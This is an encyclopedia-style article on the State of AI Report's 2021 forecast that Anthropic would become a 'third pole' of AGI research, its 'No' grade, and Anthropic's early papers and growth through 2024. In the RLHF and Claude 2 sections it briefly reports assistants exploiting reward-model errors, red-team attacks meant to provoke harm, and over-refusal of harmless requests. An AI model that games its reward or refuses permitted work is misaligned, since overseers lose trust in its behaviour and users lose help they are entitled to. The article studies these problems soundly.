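# The 2021 State of AI Report forecast that Anthropic would become a third pole of AGI research

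## October 2021: what the report predicted and why

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide report on artificial intelligence (AI) that the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth began in 2018. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The fourth edition, the *State of AI Report* (2021), published on 12 October 2021, predicted that Anthropic would publish work that made it a "third pole" of research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), alongside DeepMind and OpenAI. AGI means a future machine that can match and then exceed human cognitive ability across economically valuable tasks. Anthropic, the research company that now makes the Claude language models, was then about nine months old. A year later, in the *State of AI Report* (2022), Benaich and Hogarth graded the forecast "No".

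Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI and life science companies, and has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and had invested in more than a hundred start-ups by 2021. In 2023 he became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce. Benaich and Hogarth wrote in their launch note that they wanted the report to provoke "an informed conversation about the state of AI", and they asked readers for their views on the predictions.

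They also mark their own past forecasts. Of the eight from 2020, they gave five a "Yes", one a "Sort of" and two a "No", and some of the marks were generous. They gave a "Yes" to the forecast of the first language model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) because Microsoft had shown that it could train models larger than that, although it was unclear whether such models learned anything better. They also gave a "Yes" to the forecast that the chipmaker Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, although the deal, which was late and under investigation, was still pending. Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, a newsletter for Fortune, called them half-right about the Arm deal.

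### The wording

The third of Hogarth and Benaich's eight predictions was that "Anthropic publishes on the level of GPT, Dota ..." The prediction combines three claims: Anthropic would publish research within the year, the research would be on the level of three famous systems, and it would put the company in the same class as DeepMind and OpenAI.

Anyone can check the first claim, but the other two require judgment. The authors named no outside judge and set no number for "on the level of", so the verdict would rest on their own opinion. In 2020 they had likewise predicted a "major breakthrough" from DeepMind in biology and another from Facebook in 3D computer vision, and later decided for themselves that the first had happened and the second had not. Other predictions on the 2021 slide were more exact. The authors forecast that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value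 of $500 billion, and that the programming framework JAX's monthly share of new code repositories, as counted by the website PapersWithCode, would rise from 1% to 5%.

The sentence is also vague in smaller ways. "GPT" is a series of models, and the authors probably meant GPT-3, which mattered much more than the early ones. Matching any one of the three systems would presumably count, since no single paper could resemble them all. The report does not include AGI among the terms it defines at the front. "To establish itself" can state an aim, in which case a strong enough paper would fulfill the prediction, or a result, in which case other people also have to start treating Anthropic as a peer of the two leaders. Kahn read it as a result, writing of "breakthrough experiments" that would position the company alongside DeepMind and OpenAI.

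### AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and GPT-3

AlphaGo, built by DeepMind in London, is the oldest of the yardsticks. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, against roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how two kinds of neural network reduced the search. A policy network suggests promising moves. The team trained one version on 30 million positions from games on an online server, and it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A second version then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A value network, trained on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, estimates who will win from a given position. During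 a match the program simulates many lines of play, favouring moves that have scored well so far or that the policy network rates highly. It scores the positions it reaches by combining the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick playout to the end of the game.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full-sized game, and Silver and colleagues noted that people had thought this was at least a decade away. Later in 2016, AlphaGo also beat the world champion.

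OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side sees only in part. In a match of about 45 minutes, the system makes some 20,000 decisions, each time choosing among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The network had about 159 million parameters and played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older ones. Training took ten months, during which the team changed the network more than twenty times, using a method they called "surgery" to keep what it had already learned.

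On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though the human side abandoned 3,140 of them. The system handled only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and it followed hand-written rules when buying items. The team also removed a few items that were awkward to support.

GPT-3, also from OpenAI, is a large language model, a neural network that learns to write and answer in text by predicting what comes next in very large amounts of it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type, and trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested whether a model of that size could learn a new task from the prompt alone. The user gives it no worked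 examples, one, or between ten and a hundred, and the model continues the pattern without further training.

GPT-3 could often learn a task from its prompt. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, ahead of a specially trained system that could look up documents. It scored 86.4% on a test of supplying the last word of a passage, where the previous best was 68%. It did worse on some other tests. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a smaller model trained for the purpose. Its predecessor, GPT-2, was over a hundred times smaller and, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), mostly lacked this ability to learn from the prompt.

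These three pieces of work do not clearly share one "level". AlphaGo reached an old, well-defined goal years early with a new combination of methods, and its match score was clear evidence of this. OpenAI Five's success could also be measured by a score, but Berner and colleagues attributed it mainly to running existing methods at an unprecedented scale, with a model 20 times larger than AlphaGo's trained for 25 times as long. GPT-3 had no comparable match against a champion, and on several tests it did worse than smaller specialised models. The case for calling it a landmark rested on its breadth and on how others reacted. By October 2021 Hogarth and Benaich could list language models that had followed GPT-3 from Beijing, the Korean company Naver and the German start-up Aleph Alpha.

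The prediction may have required only work that the field would recognise as a landmark. That reading is reasonable, but it fits poorly with a twelve-month deadline. The importance of a match against a world champion is clear within an afternoon, whereas it may take a year of others imitating a language model before anyone can tell how much it mattered.

### The case for Anthropic

Hogarth and Benaich gave their reasons on two slides, both titled "AI Governance: enter Anthropic as a potential third pole for AGI research". The forecast itself does not include the word "potential".

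Hogarth and Benaich's first reason was the people at Anthropic. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led a group that had left OpenAI, where he had been vice president of research and she vice president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine colleagues who left with them; Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported around twelve. Hogarth and Benaich credited Dario Amodei with pioneering OpenAI's work on large language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also singled out Tom Brown, who built the infrastructure for training across many machines as the models grew from 1.5 billion to 170 billion parameters, and Chris Olah, who had led research into how neural networks work internally.

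This was strong evidence for one of the three yardsticks. Six of the eight people named on the slide are authors on the GPT-3 paper, with Brown and Ben Mann listed first. None of the eight is an author on the Dota or AlphaGo papers. A reader could fairly expect this team to produce another important language model, but had less reason to expect a game-playing system. Neither slide cited any result of Anthropic's own.

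The second reason was money. Anthropic (2021) announced in May that it had raised $124 million in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The company planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand, and Dario Amodei expected it to concentrate on research in the near term. With this funding and focus, Anthropic was fairly likely to publish, which was the first part of the forecast.

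The rest of the case was about safety and control, so the slides appeared in the report's politics section. Anthropic called itself an AI safety and research company and had registered as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It also planned a committee of people with no ties to the company or its backers, which would have the final say on matters such as board membership. Hogarth and Benaich placed these slides directly after one on DeepMind's failed attempt to win more independence from its owner, Google. They saw Anthropic partly as an experiment in how to govern an AGI lab, but this part of its appeal had no bearing on whether it would match AlphaGo within a year.

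The State of AI Report also estimated that 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on alignment, the study of how to give increasingly powerful AI systems goals that fit humanity's. That was the highest share among the seven organisations compared. The underlying numbers were small and rather uncertain. The report's summary counted fewer than 50 safety researchers at the major labs, while a later passage counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven organisations. The report also judged DeepMind's alignment team to be the largest. If that is right, Anthropic had fewer than 50 people working on alignment, and so a total staff of fewer than about 120.

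DeepMind was far bigger than Anthropic. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* put DeepMind's workforce at over 1,000 and its 2019 staff costs at £473 million. Anthropic's entire funding would have covered less than three months of those costs. DeepMind's 2020 revenue was about $1.13 billion, and Kahn pointed out that all of it came from Google and other companies in the same group. To raise capital, OpenAI had instead turned itself from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company, which limits what its investors can earn, and had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, as Analytics India Magazine reported. Microsoft had also supplied the computing cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

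In the year before the forecast, DeepMind had presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and had trained agents that could play games they had not encountered before. OpenAI had released CLIP, which links images to text, the image generator DALL-E, and Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that writes computer code. To become a third pole, Anthropic would have to catch up with two labs that were still advancing. Twelve months was also a short time for a new company to do this, since training OpenAI Five alone had taken ten.

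### Hogarth's investment

Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in the outcome. He and Benaich disclosed that investment, and Hogarth's investments in three other companies, on the conflicts-of-interest slide, three slides after the forecast. They declared no stake in Anthropic for Benaich. Anthropic had named five investors "and others" in its only funding round to that date, and Hogarth was probably one of the others.

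The State of AI Report disclosed that Hogarth, one of its two authors, owned part of Anthropic, but the disclosure was easy to miss. It came at the very end, after the staff count from the authors' own research, the praise and the forecast. The earlier slide about Anthropic's funding named Tallinn and Moskovitz but not Hogarth.

The stake gave Hogarth a reason to hope that the forecast would come true, and perhaps to rate Anthropic's chances too highly. The forecast could also help the young company hire and raise money by drawing attention to it, and Fortune carried the prediction on the day the report came out. None of this makes the forecast insincere. Hogarth had invested his own money on the same opinion, he may have known more about the company's plans than outsiders did, and the team's record at OpenAI was public. The conflict of interest was more serious for the grading, because there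 was no agreed measure of success and an investor in Anthropic would help decide whether it had succeeded. The mark he and Benaich eventually gave went against his interest.

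## October 2021 to October 2022: Anthropic's first papers and the grade

Anthropic published at least six research papers between the State of AI Report of 12 October 2021 and the next edition on 11 October 2022, so it met the easiest part of the forecast. Three of them, from December 2021, March 2022 and September 2022, are about mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out a neural network's computations by studying its parts. The other three, from December 2021, April 2022 and September 2022, are about training language models to be useful and safe assistants. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic's best-known early training method and builds on the April paper, but it came out in December, two months too late to count.

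### Induction heads

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and usually also an MLP block, which processes each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed transformers with no MLP blocks and at most two layers, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3. They rewrote the calculation as a sum of paths from input to output so they could examine each one separately. In the two-layer models they found a mechanism they named the induction head.

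An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A now appears again, the head makes B more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head can then find an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copy it. For example, once "Dursleys" has appeared in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model will complete a later "Durs" with "leys". The rule works for any A and B, even random ones, so it doesn't depend on having memorized common phrases.

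*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 8 March 2022) proposed that this mechanism might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is the use of earlier text to predict later text better, as when GPT-3 picks up a task from its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference, in nats, between a model's error on the 50th token of a text and its error on the 500th.

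"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, using copies saved during training. In the models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed over the same period. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such change.

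Since both changes might have had some third cause, Olsson and colleagues also altered the models. An attention head finds earlier tokens by comparing the current token with a "key" computed for each of them. The team let every head blend a token's key with that of the token before it:

new key of token j = σ(α) × key of token j + (1 − σ(α)) × key of token j−1

The head learns the number α in training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models now made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before. The team also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in the small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

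The evidence for large models was weaker. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the team had at most 15 saved copies of each model in that series and no complete set of removal experiments for them. In that largest model they found heads that fitted their narrow definition and also did something more abstract. One linked corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another matched made-up lines to earlier lines of the same category, with about 65% of its attention on correct examples. Still, Olsson and colleagues described their case for large models as mainly correlational and noted that other mechanisms built from several heads might form at the same time.

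Later research has supported part of the hypothesis. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on an artificial sequence task fell to chance, whereas switching off an equal number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters also lost most of its ability but stayed above chance. This is causal evidence from ordinary language models, though induction heads probably matter unusually much for this task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues were still studying why the heads form in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). In a simplified setting, they found that the training time needed for the heads to form grows with the square of the length of the text.

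The third interpretability paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, appeared in September 2022. In it, Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah used very small networks to demonstrate superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes networks harder to interpret because a single neuron may represent several unrelated things.

### The helpful and harmless assistant

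Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021) that a well-aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They tested some simple ways to achieve this on seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The simplest was to put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question. This improved the behaviour of large models with almost no loss of their other abilities. They also compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to rank answers. Ranking worked much better when answers varied in quality by degree, as with summaries, but the two methods worked about equally well when an answer could only pass or fail.

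*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes an assistant trained on people's choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highly.

Anthropic first collected the preferences by paying workers to hold written conversations with a model, nearly always one with 52 billion parameters, and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. The labels were noisy, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

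Bai and colleagues then trained a preference model to give every reply a score, r. The scores translate into a probability that a person will prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. In the last step, the assistant answered a large set of prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores. A small penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the original language model.

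A weakness of this method is that an assistant can learn to exploit mistakes in the preference model, which is least reliable for very good replies because its training data included few of them. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the workers new versions of the assistant roughly every week for about five weeks, and used the new comparisons to retrain both models. To test whether this helped, they trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, but included comparisons from the later rounds for only one. The workers clearly preferred that assistant.

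RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised them for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on nearly every test. This suggested that a large model could be made better behaved without becoming less capable, a useful result for a safety company. The workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned that this preference might not carry over to real tasks.

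Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained on only one did worse than chance at judging the other. Many early versions of the assistant gave exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to their data collection. Because the workers had picked the more harmful reply, the assistant learned what to avoid but had no examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

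*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (September 2022) covers the attacks in more depth. Anthropic's researchers compared four types of model at three sizes. Larger models trained with RLHF were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other types showed no such trend. Anthropic also released all 38,961 attacks for others to study.

### Comparison with the yardsticks

None of the six papers reports a result like AlphaGo's or OpenAI Five's defeat of a champion, so the only realistic comparison is with GPT-3, and the assistant paper comes closest. Anthropic's largest model had less than a third as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on a third more text. That was impressive for a company in its first year or so, and it showed that the former OpenAI staff could build large models again, but it did not put Anthropic ahead of its rivals. Bai and colleagues compared their work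 with Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had come out earlier and used somewhat larger models. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with RLHF, so OpenAI had already published the central idea. Anthropic added training against harm, weekly updates and a much closer study of how the method behaves.

The work on induction heads was more original. Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for language models, and Olsson and colleagues offered an explanation for in-context learning, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. But the explanation was well supported only for small models, and it did not let anyone do anything new. The work could reasonably count as a landmark within interpretability, which was a small field. Ranking it with GPT-3 in October 2022, seven months after the Olsson paper appeared, would have been generous.

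The two established labs also had a strong year. Hogarth and Benaich credited DeepMind with new algorithms for multiplying matrices, a system that controlled the plasma in a fusion reactor, predicted structures for 200 million proteins, and evidence that most large language models had been trained on too little text. OpenAI had released the image generator DALL-E 2 and trained a model to play Minecraft from video. Given this competition, it is hard to argue that Anthropic had become a third pole.

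### "Not yet"

Hogarth and Benaich graded the Anthropic prediction "No" and gave only "Not yet" as evidence. They graded four of the eight 2021 predictions "Yes" and the other four "No".

The 2022 State of AI Report covered Anthropic's research only in its section on safety. It called the work on induction heads "significant analyses of small transformer-based language models", and reported the finding that models trained with RLHF become harder to attack as they grow. Its discussion of RLHF described InstructGPT first and gave Anthropic and DeepMind one shared sentence. A funding chart counted Anthropic's money as investment in safety, and that of start-ups such as Adept, Cohere and Inflection as investment in capabilities. The report apparently treated Anthropic more as a good safety lab than as a rival to DeepMind and OpenAI.

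Hogarth and Benaich were more lenient with two other predictions. One was that a small hybrid image-recognition model would match the best score on a standard test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the top model's parameters. They gave it a "Yes" because Google's MaxViT "almost matched" the score, with 89.53%. MaxViT had 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the top model's 2.44 billion, so it missed both conditions.

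The other prediction was that transformers would learn models of the world that reinforcement-learning agents would use to surpass human performance in "large and rich" games. Hogarth and Benaich graded it "Yes", citing DeepMind's Gato, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, and a system called IRIS, which beat human scores on 10 of 26 Atari games. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that Gato "partially proves" the prediction.

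The middle grade, "Sort of", would have suited both predictions better than "Yes". Half marks for those two would lower the 2021 score from four out of eight to three. The "No" for Anthropic was a fair reading of the prediction. Anthropic had published influential work of the right kind but on a smaller scale, which is some argument for "Sort of". The argument is weaker than for MaxViT, which came within 1.35 percentage points of its target score, because nobody could say how far Anthropic was from the level of AlphaGo.

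### The model that Anthropic held back

The graders did not know that by the summer of 2022 Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude, the assistant on which it later built its business, and had decided not to release it. The company later said it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a dangerous race to build more powerful systems.

Hogarth and Benaich's 2022 report does not mention Claude. Hogarth, as an investor, may have heard about it, but he could hardly have used confidential information to justify a public grade. Readers of the April paper, however, knew that Anthropic had a capable assistant with 52 billion parameters.

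Even if the graders had known about the unreleased model, it should not have counted, because the prediction was that Anthropic "publishes". A paper with strong results from Claude would have been enough, even without a product, just as the GPT-3 paper established that model's importance. But other researchers could not test, copy or react to a system they had never heard of. The decision not to release Claude does affect how to interpret the miss. The forecasters had assumed that a lab with strong results would want to show them, and Anthropic may have been closer to the two leaders than its publications suggested. A release that summer would have come before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November.

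### The grading rules and the record

Under the rules on the State of AI Report website, each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline that people can check within about a year. The authors add a one-line justification to each grade and promise never to edit the original wording or quietly change a verdict. They admit that grading their own forecasts involves judgment and advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits. The Anthropic forecast had no usable threshold, and its justification, "Not yet", doesn't show which papers the authors considered or what would have been enough.

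The State of AI Report has not always kept to the fixed wording of its predictions. The 2023 report predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The 2024 report broadened this to "acquires or builds", according to a note on the report's scorecard, and graded it a hit.

Hogarth and Benaich also revisited six older predictions in the 2022 report, on a slide headed "better late than never". They changed four misses to "Yes" and one to "Sort of", and confirmed an earlier "Yes". One of the changed grades was for a 2019 prediction that a major AI company would substantially change how it governed itself. They now counted it as fulfilled because Anthropic had set itself up as a public benefit corporation. That is a stretch, since a new company choosing its legal form has not changed anything. It also fits poorly with the previous slide, where they judged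 that Anthropic, now counted as a "major AI company", had not yet joined the leading labs.

The online scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), drops these second verdicts and keeps the original grade for all six, including the five that the authors had raised. It covers every edition through 2026 and still lists the Anthropic forecast as a miss, with the same comment, "Not yet." Under the one-year rule, nothing Anthropic did after October 2022 could change the grade.

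Through its 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had graded 69 predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The eight predictions from 2021 scored 50% with half credit, slightly below average. The report's current definition of a partial hit includes "a threshold that was approached but not crossed", which describes MaxViT well, but the scorecard still counts both of the generous grades from 2022 as full hits.

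The analysis attributes the report's missed predictions to "timing, more than direction". Its main example is a 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This did not happen in the year the prediction covered, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The analysis also acknowledges that the report sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as when it expected Apple to lead in AI that runs on personal devices. It does not discuss the Anthropic forecast, but the grade of "Not yet" implies that this miss, too, was considered a problem of timing.

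## December 2022 to 2024: Constitutional AI, Claude and a place among the leading labs

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, describes a way to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. People write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applies them. The researchers wanted to correct their April 2022 assistant's habit of refusing to discuss sensitive topics, which arose because the workers rating its replies had rewarded evasion.

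### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complies with harmful requests. In the first phase, this assistant corrects its own answers. For example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Following a written instruction, it then checks that answer for anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Following a second instruction, it rewrites the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

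The team did this four times for each of 182,831 harmful prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a language model had generated the rest. The researchers then took a language model with no training as an assistant and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the first answers and the criticism. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts.

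In the second phase, an AI judge replaces the human judges of harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge, a separate language model, receives the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and the two answers labelled A and B. One of the principles asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded how strongly the judge favoured each letter, and scaled the two probabilities so that they added up to one:

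target for B = p(B) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose in the wifi case A is a bare refusal and B explains the problem with hacking. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.6, the target for B is 0.75. A preference model then learns to score answers so that its predictions match these targets. Under the formula Anthropic used for its earlier assistant, a 75% preference means B scores about 1.1 points more than A. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, so it becomes more likely to explain why it won't help. People still decided what counted as helpful, because the preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

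The team also tried letting the judge reason step by step before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% fixed most of the problem.

### Results and influence

The main experiments used models with 52 billion parameters, the same size as in April. Crowdworkers made 18,409 comparisons between versions of the assistants. They judged assistants trained in both phases significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels of harm, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Assistants trained only in the first phase did not outperform those trained on human labels. The finished assistants almost never evaded a question.

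This comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The researchers told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the older kind of assistant had learned from preferences given before that instruction existed. Some of the gap between the two probably came from the change in instructions.

Self-criticism also added little for large models, which did almost as well when they revised their answers without criticising them first. The 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate. When a user asked how to shoplift, its fourth criticism was that frank talk about the law might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned any. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, though the team thought it made the answers more varied.

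Too much training made the assistant scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. The researchers had also chosen the principles in an ad hoc way, and they warned that the method could make harmful systems easier to train and tempt developers to release models that few people had observed. In the blog post *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids*, Scott Alexander thought the method did not go far towards solving alignment, because developers would train a model on a limited range of situations and then release it.

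Other labs also used AI feedback, though not necessarily because of Anthropic. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes using GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric during training, a method OpenAI may well have developed independently. Later in 2023, Google researchers reported that AI preferences worked about as well as human ones for training a model to summarise text, and the company Hugging Face trained its open model Zephyr on GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers.

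Constitutional AI comes closer to the forecast's standard than any of Anthropic's papers from the forecast window. It changed how people train assistants, and GPT-3 was likewise important partly because of what others did with the idea. But it gave models no striking new ability and kept most of the existing RLHF procedure, and the researchers acknowledged that others had used very similar self-criticism methods. It was an important training method, but not a landmark on the scale of AlphaGo. If it had appeared in September 2022, "Sort of" would have been a reasonable grade.

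### Why Anthropic kept some research private

Three months later, Anthropic explained why it was unlikely to publish the kind of work the forecasters had in mind. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes research on making models safer, or testing whether they are safe, from capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

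Anthropic's examples of capabilities research include writing, game playing, more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning. All three of the forecast's points of comparison were therefore the kind of work that Anthropic preferred to keep private. The company could have matched DeepMind and OpenAI internally and still not fulfilled the forecast, which required it to publish.

Anthropic announced this policy five months after the forecast window closed and did not say when it had begun. The papers it published during the window fit the policy, as does its decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. Benaich and Hogarth had some warning that labs might withhold research, since in 2018 they had predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work. According to the State of AI Report, they graded that forecast a success, partly because of how OpenAI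 had handled GPT-2.

Secrecy is weak evidence of progress, since outsiders cannot tell a hidden breakthrough from no breakthrough. Anthropic wrote that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that Claude had been well ahead in 2022. OpenAI was becoming more secretive too, and its GPT-4 report left out the model's size, training data and methods. From 2023 on, tests of released models were a better guide than papers to how these companies compared.

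Anthropic also explained why a company worried about AI would build powerful models. It said that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models. The company admitted that the trade-off was difficult. It did not want its research to hasten the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying models far less capable than the best of the time.

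### Claude, new investors and the White House

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, after trials with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023). OpenAI announced GPT-4 at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* noted that this drew some attention away from Claude's launch, and that Claude accepted only text, while GPT-4 also accepted images.

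Claude 2 followed in July 2023, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* records. It could read much longer documents than most rivals but was clearly weaker than GPT-4. It ranked below even the first Claude on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Many users complained that it refused harmless requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, the later Claude 2.1 refused about a quarter of the harmless requests.

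Investors were more enthusiastic. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, before the exchange collapsed, and in May 2023 Anthropic raised another $450 million in a round led by Spark Capital. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) called Anthropic an OpenAI competitor that had "just received billions from Amazon". Google, already an investor, agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon and Google also sold Anthropic computing power, so some of the money would come back to them.

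Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that the company had raised more than $7 billion and grown from roughly 50 people in the summer of 2022 to around 500. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected a frontier model in 2024 to cost about $1 billion, roughly eight times Anthropic's original funding of $124 million.

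The State of AI Report also counts these investments as fulfilling a 2022 prediction by Hogarth and Benaich that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. Its scorecard cites the up to $4 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2023, while its *The Calls We Got Right* cites the $450 million round in May. Either sum is large enough, but Anthropic was a doubtful example of a dedicated alignment organisation by then, because it sold a commercial assistant and Amazon was investing for commercial reasons.

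Anthropic gained outside recognition in 2023. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. The meeting took place 19 months after the forecast and about seven months after it was graded "No". On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most capable models.

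The number of leading labs had also fallen. On 20 April Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In 2021 Brain had a better claim than Anthropic to be the third centre of AI research, since its researchers had helped to invent the transformer. The merger strengthened DeepMind but removed a competitor for third place. Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models, so the four companies at the White House depended on three leading labs: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

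Neither event ranked the companies' research, however. Meta also trained large language models but was absent from both. Anthropic's reputation for caution made it an obvious guest at a meeting about risk. Politicians and rivals were treating Anthropic as a peer of the leading labs while its best public model was still weaker than OpenAI's.

### Claude 3 catches GPT-4

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes, called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Opus, the largest, scored 86.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-4's 86.4%. It also did well on GPQA, a set of science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, getting about 50% right on a first attempt. People with doctorates in the relevant subject get 65% to 75%.

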